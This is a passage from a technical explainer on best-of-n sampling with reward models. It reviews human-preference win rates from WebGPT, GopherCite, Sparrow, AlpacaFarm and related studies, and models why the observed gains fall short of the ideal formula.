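Nakano and colleagues give an exact win rate only for n = 64 and plot the others. The plot's vertical axis ends at about 75%, so best-of-4 must also have fallen short of its ideal rate of 80%. Still, OpenAI later wrote that even best-of-4 "provided a significant boost to human preferences".

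The baseline was stronger here than in the summarization experiment, where a random draw was worse than the model's temperature-0 summary. The WebGPT team used human evaluations to choose a sampling temperature of 0.8, and also tuned how long to train the base model on the demonstrations. This tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between the base model and the one they trained with reinforcement learning. With a poorly tuned base model, the 68% preference rate would probably have been higher, even though selection would have been no better.

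The team also examined 64 answers from the base model to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. Eight noted that there is no standard wedding, but two of the eight said this only about American weddings. One of those two had the highest reward score, so best-of-64 would return it. The six answers that made the point more generally were better, at least in that respect, and a different selector might have chosen one of them.

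### Why reinforcement learning did less well

The team also trained the base model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model. People preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's 58% of the time, which is odds of about 1.4 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this result and the one for best-of-64 against the base model imply that people would prefer best-of-64 to the trained model about 61% of the time.

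Reinforcement learning did less well than best-of-64, even though it changed the outputs more. The team stopped training when the KL divergence from the base model was about 12 nats per browsing session, whereas the divergence for best-of-64 is at most 3.2 nats. Much of the extra change apparently didn't improve the answers.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference but don't test them separately. The simplest is that best-of-64 gets 64 attempts at each question, while the trained model gets one. Several attempts may be especially useful on the web, because a model has to choose which links to open before it can read the pages. Best-of-64 can follow many links, and the selector then compares the answers with access to what each session found.

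The reward model may also have been better suited to best-of-n. Most of the answers in its training data came from models like the base model, with or without selection. It was trained on fewer answers of the kind that reinforcement learning produces, so it may have been more likely to overrate them. Finally, reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, and a bad choice makes the result worse, while best-of-n needs little more than a value for n.

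The first two reasons would apply to any task where extra attempts turn up new information. The other two depend on how the team collected its data and how well it tuned the training, so a different team might have found a smaller gap.

Reinforcement learning slightly improved answers when no selection was used, but it did not clearly improve best-of-64 answers. If its gain had carried over in full, best-of-64 answers from the trained model would have beaten best-of-64 answers from the base model about 58% of the time. One likely reason is that both methods exploit the same reward model, including its mistakes. Another is that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves fewer distinct answers to select from.

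### Comparisons with human answers

People usually quote two other results from the same work:

| Output | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | Single draw from the base model | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, single draw | Single draw from the base model | 58% |
| Best-of-64 | Answers by people using the same browser | 56% |
| Best-of-64 | Highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

The 69% preference rate against Reddit is close to the 68% rate against a single draw only by coincidence. The last two rows measure how good the whole system was, and give little evidence of how much selection contributed.

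For these comparisons, the team tested three systems: best-of-4 from a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 from one with 13 billion, and best-of-64 from one with 175 billion. Each used a reward model the same size as its base model. Between the second system and the third, n quadrupled, but the base model and reward model also became 13 times larger. If the third system does better, it is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra samples.

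Measuring how much selection helped against human answers would require comparing those answers with single draws from the 175-billion-parameter model. The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate. Best-of-64 answers beat those written by people using the browser at odds of 1.27 to 1, and beat single draws at 2.1 to 1. A single draw should therefore beat the human answers at odds of about 0.6 to 1, a win rate of 37%. On this estimate, selection raised the win rate from 37% to 56%. Nakano and colleagues likewise doubted that answers from a model trained only to imitate people would be preferred to human answers more than half the time.

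The same calculation doesn't work for the Reddit answers, because the team hired new judges and removed the references from WebGPT's answers. The Reddit answers also varied in quality, since many ELI5 questions get only a few low-effort replies. WebGPT's style differed from that of Reddit users too, so judges may have been able to guess which answer was which. For these reasons, Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with people using the browser more meaningful.

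### Predicting win rates with two reward models

Because human comparisons took so long, the team also used a model to predict win rates. The selector's own scores would overstate the gain, because the answer with the highest of 64 scores often ranks first partly because its score is too high. The team therefore trained a second reward model, the validation model, on separate comparisons and used it to score the selector's picks. Errors caused by quirks in the selector's training data are less likely to appear in the validation model's scores.

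The team also reused answers to estimate how good best-of-16 is. With 64 answers, they averaged the score of the selector's pick over every possible group of 16, since the selector could have been given any of these groups. Using a new set of 16 answers for each pick would have given only four picks to average.

There are about 490 trillion such groups, but a formula makes it unnecessary to go through them. Sort the N answers by the selector's score, from worst to best. The answer at position i wins a group of n if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The share of groups that it wins is

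C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is the average of the validation scores, with these shares as weights.

With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The lowest-ranked answer wins none of them, the next wins one, the third wins two, and the top answer wins all three of its pairs. The weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Suppose the validation model gives the four answers scores of −0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.8, in the selector's order from worst to best. The estimate for best-of-2 is then (0.2 + 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.8) / 6, or about 0.77. The same four answers give an estimate for every n up to 4:

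| n | Weights, from worst to best | Estimated score | Predicted win rate against a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.77 | 60% |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.85 | 62% |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.80 | 61% |

The last column shows the sigmoid of the gain over n = 1. The predicted win rate falls slightly at n = 4 because the answer the selector scores highest gets only the second-highest score from the validation model. On a single question this could easily be chance, so the team averaged the estimates over many questions.

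Averaging over groups has limited benefit because the groups overlap heavily, and 490 trillion of them still contain only the information in 64 answers. When n equals N, there is only one group, so the method is no better than generating n answers and scoring the one selected.

The predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64, the largest value that people judged. Nakano and colleagues expected the predictions to become too high at some larger n, because the validation model would eventually be overoptimized too. That model is separate from the selector, but it was trained on the same contractors' judgments and probably shares some of the selector's errors. For example, if both models overrate answers with many citations, a larger n would turn up answers with still more citations, and both scores would keep rising after people stopped seeing any improvement.

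Gao and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because their gold model is the judge. WebGPT's validation model was also less reliable for models trained with reinforcement learning, so the team used it mainly for best-of-n.

### More answers or a larger model

Running a larger model might be a better use of the computation needed to generate 64 answers. The team used the validation model's scores to compare combinations of model size and n, and concluded that using some selection, but not too much, is usually worth the computation. OpenAI presented the three systems as suited to three computing budgets.

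A rough measure of the cost is the number of parameters times the number of answers:

| Parameters | n | Parameters × n |
|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 3 billion |
| 13 billion | 16 | 208 billion |
| 175 billion | 64 | 11,200 billion |

By this measure, 16 answers from the 13-billion-parameter model took slightly more compute than one answer from the 175-billion-parameter model. The team placed the smaller model's best-of-16 on its estimated efficiency frontier, meaning that no combination using less compute did better. The smaller model's best-of-16 must therefore have scored at least about as well as a single answer from the larger model.

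Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the base model's size raised the validation score by roughly 0.09 points, though the trend was noisy. Doubling n gained slightly more on average. The 68% win rate for the best of 64 answers over a single answer corresponds to a gain of about 0.75 points across six doublings, or about 0.125 points each. Under ideal conditions, each doubling would have gained 0.69 points of Bradley–Terry score. Later draws usually add less than early ones, so at some n a larger model becomes the better choice. At the highest budget, though, the team was already using its largest model and could only add more draws.

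These figures exclude the cost of training, which is higher for a larger model. But for a system that answers millions of questions, generating 64 answers to each one could easily cost more than the extra training.

A more accurate reward model could also raise the win rate without sampling more answers. Doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting people's choices, while doubling its size added only 0.4 points. However, doubling WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons would have taken about 2,700 hours, at ten minutes per comparison. In the summarization experiments, increasing the reward model's size helped more than adding data.

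## Do other human evaluations show the same pattern?

Several other teams have had people judge best-of-n outputs, usually as part of a larger project. Most found that selection helps, but wherever they give figures, the gain is far smaller than the ideal formula predicts, as it was for WebGPT. The win rates range from 42% to about 70%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the outputs were compared with.

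### Answers backed by quotes

DeepMind's GopherCite is the system most similar to WebGPT. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, fine-tuned a 280-billion-parameter model to answer a question and support the answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. The system sends the question to Google and shows the model one of the top results for each answer it writes, whereas WebGPT browses. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 33,000 human comparisons, then picks an answer. With 64 answers, the reward model is choosing among sources as well as wordings.

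Three people rated each answer. They marked whether it was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The table shows how often answers passed both tests.

| Questions | Base model | Single answer | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual | Supervised | 50.4% | 80.0% (n = 64) |
| Short factual | Reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% (n = 64) |
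| ELI5 | Supervised | 36.4% | 57.9% (n = 64) |
| ELI5 | Reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 66.9% (n = 16) |

There were only 115 factual questions and 121 from ELI5, so each figure has a 90% margin of error of 6 to 8 points.

We can convert these pass rates to win rates by assuming that a judge prefers any answer that passes to any that fails, and calls everything else a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the selected answer's win rate is 50% plus half the difference in pass rates. For the supervised model, this gives about 65% on factual questions and 61% on ELI5, a little below WebGPT's 68%.

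Because of the ties, even a perfect selector would win only about 75% of the time on factual questions and 82% on ELI5. If at least one of the 64 answers to each question was good enough to pass, the reward model achieved about 60% of the possible gain on factual questions and about a third on ELI5.

Menick and colleagues also varied n and found that the pass rate rose with n, with diminishing returns. But on ELI5, people found the reinforcement learning model's selected answers less plausible as n grew. The team used n = 16 for that model because that value had done best in this experiment, so the 66.9% is probably slightly too high.

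The selected answers did less well against answers from people. People preferred the supervised model's best-of-64 answers to the factual dataset's own answers 49.5% of the time, and to top Reddit answers with links 41.7% of the time. As with WebGPT's comparisons with human answers, these figures measure the whole system. Menick and colleagues add that raters often chose an answer for its structure rather than its content.

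The team also tested GopherCite on questions designed to attract false answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. Across the whole set, 59% of best-of-16 answers were rated both plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative. Selection improves the qualities raters are asked to judge, which here did not include truth.

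### Replies in a conversation

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, holds conversations and follows a list of rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, had it write eight replies at each turn, four without searching the web and four based on different search results. The selector gave each reply the score

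σ(r − r̄) · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m),

where r is the reply's score from a preference model, r̄ is the average such score, and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. This selector deliberately departs from the judges' preferences, though not by much. With 20 rules, a reply that has only a 10% chance of following one of them, but certainly follows the rest, loses about 11% of its score.

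People chose the best of three replies. One came from the version of Sparrow under test and two from an untrained baseline, one with a web search and one without. Choosing at random would pick each reply 33% of the time. If the eight draws and both opponents all came independently from one model, an ideal selector would win 8 times out of 10, by the same argument that gives n/(n+1) for one opponent.

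Selection raised the preference rate for the baseline itself, a supervised version and a version trained with reinforcement learning. Glaese and colleagues plot these rates without giving the numbers, but they list how often people judged replies with evidence to be both plausible and supported. Selection raised this share from 57% to 76% for the supervised version. For the reinforcement learning version, choosing from eight replies instead of two raised it from 68% to 78%.

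The untrained baseline barely changed, from 70% to 71%. However, these rates cover only replies that gave evidence. With selection, the baseline gave evidence in 88% of the cases that needed it, up from 70%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the share of factual turns with a well-supported reply rose from about 49% to 62%.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest evidence outside OpenAI that people's preference for best-of-n outputs keeps rising with n. The Anthropic team tested n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 with the same 52-billion-parameter base model and a selector of the same size. Crowdworkers chatted with two systems at once and picked the better of two replies at every step. Best-of-64 takes longer to reply, so the team showed the two replies only once both were ready, to stop workers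 from judging by speed.

In Bai and colleagues' evaluation, larger values of n did clearly better, up to 64. The results are Elo scores, which are Bradley–Terry scores multiplied by about 174. Under ideal conditions, each quadrupling of n would add 241 points, and best-of-64 would score 724 points above a single reply. WebGPT's 68% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 131 points. Bai and colleagues show their scores only in a chart, so their text supports the direction of the curve but not a precise win rate. They also discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure, which tends to widen the gaps between systems.

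In another result from the same paper, crowdworkers preferred an Anthropic model's replies to those of professional writers 56% of the time. The team generated 17 replies to each prompt and ranked them by score, but showed people the median reply rather than the top one, so this isn't a best-of-n result. The median of 17 draws is on average at the 50th percentile, so this procedure guards against an unusually bad reply but lacks the benefit of picking the best one.

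### When selection gains little or nothing

*Reranking Overgenerated Responses for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Hu, Vulić and colleagues, 2022) reports no improvement from one selector. The base model handled practical requests such as finding a restaurant. It wrote 20 replies for each turn, and a small language model, the selector, picked one. One kind of selector classified each reply as good or bad, and the other found the training examples most similar to the reply and counted how many were good.

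Neither selector learned from human preferences. A training reply counted as good if it was at least as similar to the dataset's reference reply as the base model's greedy reply was. The model writes a greedy reply at temperature zero, taking the most likely word at each step.

Six people each judged 100 dialogues. They preferred the classifier's picks to the greedy replies 49.5% of the time, and the similarity-based selector's picks to the greedy replies 57.8% of the time. They preferred the similarity-based selector's picks to the classifier's 55.8% of the time.

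The classifier could still have been useful despite the 49.5%, because greedy replies were better than random draws, as in the summarization experiments. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference reply, greedy replies scored 18.0 and random draws 15.8. The best classifier scored 20.0 and the best similarity-based selector 19.6, so the BLEU scores didn't indicate that people would see an improvement from only one of them.

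The judges also disagreed a lot. Hu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.28 and 0.26 for the comparisons with greedy replies, and 0.16 for the comparison between selectors. If the two options were about equally popular, two judges gave the same verdict about 64%, 63% and 58% of the time. Many replies were so similar that judges had little to choose between.

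If all six people saw the same 100 dialogues, their 600 verdicts carry less information than 600 independent ones. The standard error is roughly 3 points after accounting for their agreement. The 57.8% is then probably a real gain, while the 49.5% could reflect a small gain or a small loss.

Better replies were available. Choosing the reply with the most word overlap with the reference, which is impossible in real use, would have raised BLEU by as much as 16 points, about eight times the classifier's gain. On a second dataset, 20 draws from the base model contained only about 10 different replies, and the selectors raised BLEU by less.

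*AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a larger test on everyday instructions, such as explaining the causes of the Great Depression. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B and paid 16 crowdworkers to compare its answers with those of OpenAI's Davinci003. Without selection, LLaMA's answers won 44.3% of 805 comparisons. With best-of-n they won 50.7%, but the paper gives n as 1,024 in one table and as 16 in another, where the result is rounded to 51%.

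Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two rates imply that people would prefer the selected answers to the unselected ones about 56% of the time. The gain is small for either value of n, since the ideal rate is 94% even for 16 draws. The comparison only approximates a test against a fresh draw, because the team sampled best-of-n answers at a temperature of 1.0 and single answers at 0.7.

Some of the gain may come from length, since the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers and best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. Reinforcement learning had a higher win rate than best-of-n here, at 55.1%, although the difference is less than two standard errors. In the WebGPT experiments, best-of-n did better.

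### Professional writers as judges

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tested selection on writing style. They took 100 fiction, non-fiction and marketing drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and had a model edit each one 20 times to remove clichés and other weak passages. A reward model trained on experts' edits then scored the results. Nine professional writers, who did not see the scores, ranked each first draft against a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit.

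The top-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft. On average, 0.58 of its two opponents ranked above it, so it won about 70% of its comparisons. Its win rate against the random edit alone was probably a little lower, since the writers ranked random edits above first drafts on average.

The random edit came from the same 20 as the winner, so a perfect selector's choice would have beaten it every time unless both were the same edit. The team also removed edits that scored below the first draft before choosing one at random, which should have made the random edit stronger than one drawn from all 20.

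The paper's abstract reports that the experts preferred the higher-scoring text in 66% of all the pairs they ranked, which is a different measure from the win rate. They agreed with the scores more often when the gap between them was larger. On the reward model's 10-point scale, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was more than 3 points.

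The result might not carry over to other judges. On a set of comparisons by ordinary internet users, the same reward model predicted the preferred text 51% of the time, when chance is 50%. None of the models Chakrabarty and colleagues tested got above 60% on this set, and they suggest that these judgments are noisier. Still, with those users as judges, best-of-20 might have shown almost no gain.

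### The results side by side

The table gives 90% margins in percentage points, converted from standard errors where a study reports those. The entries marked "derived" come from the calculations above and are not published win rates.

| Study | Task | Selector | n | Opponent | Judges | Win rate | Margin | More than one n? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menick and colleagues, 2022 | Factual answers | Reward model | 64 | Single answer | Screened contractors | 65% (derived) | ±5 | Yes |
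| Same | ELI5 answers | Reward model | 64 | Single answer | Screened contractors | 61% (derived) | ±5 | Yes |
| Same | Factual answers | Reward model | 64 | Dataset's answers | Screened contractors | 49.5% | ±8 | Yes |
| Same | ELI5 answers | Reward model | 64 | Reddit answers | Screened contractors | 41.7% | ±7 | No |
| Glaese and colleagues, 2022 | Dialogue | Preference and rule models | 8 | Two baseline replies | Paid raters | Higher than without selection (chart) | – | No |
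| Same | ELI5 answers | Preference and rule models | 4 | GopherCite, best-of-16 | Paid raters | 63% | ±7 | No |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Dialogue | Preference model | 4, 16, 64 | Other systems | Crowdworkers | Rises with n (chart) | – | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues, 2022 | Practical requests | Classifier | 20 | Greedy reply | 6 participants | 49.5% | ±5 (derived) | No |
| Same | Practical requests | Similarity-based | 20 | Greedy reply | 6 participants | 57.8% | ±5 (derived) | No |
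| *AlpacaFarm*, 2023 | Instructions | Reward model | 16 or 1,024 | Davinci003 | 16 crowdworkers | 50.7% | ±3 | Yes |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025 | Edited prose | Reward model | 20 | First draft and random edit | 9 professional writers | About 70% (derived) | – | No |

These rows don't show how win rate changes with n, because they compare different systems against different opponents. The 63% at n = 4 is for Sparrow against GopherCite, while the lowest rate at n = 64, 42%, is for GopherCite against popular Reddit answers. Plotting them together would wrongly suggest that extra draws make answers worse. Sparrow beat GopherCite with a quarter as many draws because it was a different system with different training.

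Comparisons with unselected output from the same or a similar model are more consistent. The derived win rates are 65% and 61% for GopherCite, about 70% for the edited prose and 56% for *AlpacaFarm*. WebGPT's measured rate was 68%. The ideal rate is at least 94% in every case. People preferred the selected outputs across quite different tasks, but usually only about as often as they would if selection were ideal and n were one or two.

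Only a few of the studies show how preference changes with n. Bai and colleagues' results indicate that preference rises with n up to 64, as do most of Menick and colleagues' measurements. In *AlpacaFarm*, people's preference rose and then fell as the methods optimized harder, but the text describes best-of-n and training methods together, without a separate curve for best-of-n. Glaese and colleagues and Chakrabarty and colleagues found gains but did not show how those gains depend on n. In the newest study in the table, from 2025, people judged best-of-n outputs only at n = 20.

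The table may also make selection look better than it is. Most of these teams used best-of-n as part of a system they were trying to improve, and a team that saw no benefit would have had less reason to publish the comparison.

### Can a model replace the human judges?

Measuring how the preference rate changes with n takes many comparisons at each n, and a language model can make them cheaply. *AlpacaFarm* paid $242 for people to judge one system on 805 instructions, while its simulated annotators cost about $12 per 1,000 comparisons. But a model that agrees with people on ordinary pairs can still give the wrong curve.

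In the *AlpacaFarm* experiments, GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%). When the experiments used GPT-4's preferences both to train the reward model and to judge the results, win rates kept rising as the methods optimized harder, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning. When people filled both roles, win rates eventually fell, and reinforcement learning did better.

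GPT-4's consistency may explain the difference. Its individual verdicts differed from its majority verdict about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. More consistent training data should produce a more accurate reward model that stays reliable at a larger n. Because the experiment changed both the selector's training data and the judge, it can't show how much of the difference came from using GPT-4 as the judge.

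To reproduce the fall, the team used 13 simulated annotators and randomly reversed a quarter of their training labels. This mixture ranked the methods in nearly the same order as people did, but its win rates for some systems were far from the human ones. It gave ChatGPT a win rate of 61% and LLaMA trained with reinforcement learning 47%, while people gave them 53% and 55%.

A model that agrees with people at one n may not agree with them at another. Nakano and colleagues checked their validation model against people only up to n = 64, and didn't expect it to stay accurate at much larger values. Bai and colleagues saw a related problem with reinforcement learning, where their preference model predicted much larger improvements than crowdworkers reported. Much of that gap arose because the model scored replies to prompts that differed from those in the workers' conversations.

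The choice of comparison text also matters when the judge is a model. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked language models which of two texts was better written and compared their answers with human judgments. In one set, which paired human texts with AI texts, GPT-4o nearly always preferred the AI text, so it agreed with the experts only 7.5% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a judge with this bias would strongly favor best-of-n outputs over human writing even at n = 1.

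## Why do people prefer best-of-n outputs less often than the formula says?

WebGPT's best-of-64 answers won 68% of comparisons with single draws, about 30 points below the ideal 98.5%. The gap exists mainly because judges are inconsistent and the reward model often fails to pick the answer they would like most.

The judges' inconsistency is easier to measure, because a team only has to show the same pair of outputs to two people. A rough calculation from those measurements suggests that inconsistency explains a small part of the gap between the formula's rate and the observed one, and the reward model explains most of it.

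### How often judges agree

The 73% agreement rate between WebGPT's labelers comes from about 100 comparisons that Nakano and colleagues labeled themselves and also gave to all the labelers. Labelers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries that the same model wrote at the same temperature. These pairs are a better guide to best-of-n because it also chooses among samples from one model.

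| Model that wrote both summaries | Agreement between labelers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% | 1.7 |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% | 2.6 |
| Trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 60.4% | 5.9 |

The last figure is imprecise, but a drop makes sense. A model trained on human feedback writes fewer bad summaries, so a pair of its summaries is less likely to include one that is obviously worse.

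How much labelers agree depends heavily on the pair of summaries. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the summarization data, each with 22 votes. In one, the post asked whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip across the US or see new ones. Both summaries got the question right, and the labelers split 11 to 11. In the other, only one summary explained that the writer's boyfriend was separated from his wife, and all 22 labelers preferred it.

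Some errors may be unrelated to how close the two outputs are in quality. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by having people compare video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted their reward model on the assumption that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however large the difference between the clips. Half of those random answers are wrong, so even a perfect output could win at most 95% of comparisons. At n = 64, this assumption alone lowers the formula's win rate from 98.5% to 93.6%.

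### A bell-curve model of selection

The rate at which judges agree doesn't directly give the highest win rate a selector could reach, because it comes from pairs with quality gaps of all sizes, while a good selector produces pairs in which one output is far better. A simple statistical model can relate the two rates, but it is only an illustration, and none of the human evaluations tested it.

Suppose that, for any one prompt, the quality of the base model's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The selector's scores follow the same distribution, and their correlation with quality is ρ, which is 1 for a selector that ranks outputs perfectly and 0 for one that picks at random. A judge comparing two outputs sees the true difference in quality plus a random error with variance τ².

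Let M be the highest of the n scores. The picked output's quality is then ρM on average, with variance 1 − ρ² around that average. The opponent's quality has variance 1, and the judge's error adds τ². The picked output wins if the judge sees a positive difference, so

win rate = average of Φ(a·M), where a = ρ / √(2 − ρ² + τ²).

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. With a perfect selector and a judge who makes no errors, ρ is 1 and τ is 0, so a is 1. Then Φ(M) is the percentile of the best of n draws, which averages n/(n+1), as in the ideal formula.

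The model also requires knowing how large M tends to be. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral, which for the largest of n draws becomes

average of M = n ∫ x · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The factor n·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the one from the KL derivation, with Φ(x) as the percentile.

The integral has no simple general solution, but tables and approximations are easy to find. A table from the University of Washington covers small samples, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits a polynomial that is very accurate up to n = 300.

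| n | Average of the highest score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 2.83 |

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) contains a simple formula, (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which also gives 2.34 for n = 64.

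### How much judge noise can explain

The agreement rate determines τ². Suppose two judges compare the same two random draws. The true difference in quality has variance 2, and each judge adds a separate error with variance τ². The correlation between what the two judges see is therefore r = 2/(2 + τ²), and they give the same verdict with probability

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For the formula to give WebGPT's 73%, r must be 0.66, which makes τ² about 1.0. A judge's typical error is then about as large as the spread in quality among the base model's answers.

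Even with this much judge noise (τ² = 1.0), best-of-64 with a perfect selector (ρ = 1) would still win about 94% of the time. Judges who often disagree about ordinary pairs can still recognize an outstanding answer, because the difference in quality is larger. Two random answers differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the best of 64 is on average 2.34 standard deviations better than a random one. A judge with this much noise picks the better answer 69% of the time when the gap is 0.5, 84% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 2.34.

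Judge noise would have to be far larger to explain the whole gap. For people to prefer a perfect selector's outputs only 68% of the time, τ² would have to be about 24, and two judges would then agree only 52% of the time. WebGPT's labelers agreed much more often than that.

### How good was the selector?

At n = 64, a 68% win rate corresponds to a of about 0.20. With τ² = 1.0, this makes ρ about 0.34.

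A correlation of 0.34 between the selector's scores and answer quality is weak. On average, the winning score is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, but the winning answer's quality is only 0.34 × 2.34, or 0.8, standard deviations above it. The rest of the high score is the selector's error. A perfect selector would achieve slightly higher quality by choosing from three answers.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes the same effect in other settings, such as hiring. Whenever two tests are imperfectly correlated, the top scorer on one becomes less likely to be the top scorer on the other as the number of candidates grows. That person is still usually well above average on the other test, which is why selection works.

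The model can also divide the gap between the two causes:

| Selector | Judge | Win rate at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | No errors | 98.5% |
| Perfect | 73% agreement | 94% |
| ρ = 0.34 | No errors | 72% |
| ρ = 0.34 | 73% agreement | 68% |

The weak selector lowers the preference rate by about 26 points and judge noise lowers it by about 4, and neither effect depends much on the other. On these assumptions, most of the gap comes from the selector.

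The division is different when measured in odds. Judge noise cuts a perfect selector's odds from 64:1 to about 16:1, but the weak selector's only from 2.6:1 to 2.1:1. Better judging would therefore have raised WebGPT's win rate only slightly, though it would matter more for a team with a much better reward model.

Noisy judges also cause some of the shortfall that the table attributes to the selector, because the reward model learned from their verdicts. More data can reduce this effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a similar model with normally distributed quality and noisy comparisons. In one of its constructions, judges compare every pair in a set of outputs once, and each output's score is the share of its comparisons that it won. As the set grows, the expected gap in quality between the top-scoring output and the true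 best shrinks to zero, even though every verdict is noisy.

Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They used it to compare answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of these comparisons. The formula from their analysis fitted the results closely, whether or not they added noise to the comparisons. They conclude that optimizing against a reward model is much like choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. This supports the general shape of the bell-curve model, but human preferences may behave differently.

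### Checking the estimate against the summarization data

If the bell-curve model is right, ρ = 0.34 also implies that WebGPT's reward model would agree with a labeler about two random answers from the base model 59% of the time. The correlation between the difference in scores and the difference the labeler sees is ρ·√r, which gives an agreement rate of 1/2 + arcsin(ρ·√r)/π.

Nakano and colleagues don't report this number, but Stiennon and colleagues report its equivalent for summaries. Inverting the same formula gives estimates of ρ from their agreement rates. These figures are for pairs of summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, on which two labelers agreed 68.6% of the time.

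| Selector | Agreement with a labeler | Implied ρ | Predicted win rate at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 0.32 | 66% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 65.8% | 0.64 | 80% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% | 0.82 | 86% |

The larger reward model agreed with a labeler slightly more often than another labeler did. This is possible because an error by either labeler can make two labelers disagree, while a reward model that had perfectly learned the labelers' average preference would disagree with a labeler only when that labeler made an error. In the bell-curve model, such a reward model would agree with a labeler 77% of the time.

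By this measure, WebGPT's 175-billion-parameter reward model was about as good at picking web answers as ROUGE, a count of shared words, was at picking summaries. WebGPT's task was harder, because web answers are longer than summaries and come with references. Its reward model was also trained on only about 16,000 comparisons, while the summarization dataset had about 65,000. These differences could explain a lower ρ, but probably not one as low as ROUGE's.

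A more likely explanation is that the correlation varies with answer quality. A reward model may easily distinguish clear answers from confused ones, and so have a respectable agreement rate on random pairs, but still be poor at ranking the best few of 64 answers. Best-of-64 depends mostly on that ranking. The bell-curve model uses one ρ for all levels of quality, so fitting it to the low win rate implies that the selector is poor at every level.

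ROUGE's results show the same weakness in the model. With a fixed positive ρ, the predicted win rate always rises with n, but people's preference for outputs chosen using ROUGE peaked and then fell. If the correlation weakens among the highest-scoring outputs, the predictions for the two reward models in the table are also too high.

In either case, the selector causes the shortfall. The 0.34 estimate is best read as a summary of how well selection worked at n = 64, not as the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs.

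### How much depends on the assumptions?

The 94% ceiling for a perfect selector is uncertain because it depends on how judges make errors and which pairs they saw.

WebGPT's comparison data mixed answers from models of different sizes and with different training. If the 100 shared comparisons were mixed in the same way, many of them paired answers that differed more in quality than two answers from the same model would, which made agreement easier. In the summarization project, labelers agreed 72% of the time across the mixed training data, but 68.6% of the time on pairs from the smaller supervised model. If WebGPT's agreement on same-model pairs was also 68.6%, the ceiling falls to 92%.

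The noise also depends on how much the outputs differ, because the model measures it relative to the spread in quality. If a base model's outputs varied half as much, τ² would be four times as large for the same judges. The summarization figures fit this. Agreement was 70.8% for the larger supervised model and 60.4% for the feedback-trained one, a drop the model predicts if the spread in quality fell by about 45%. At 60.4% agreement, a perfect selector would win 84% of the time, but the agreement figure has a large standard error, so anything from 74% to 90% is plausible.

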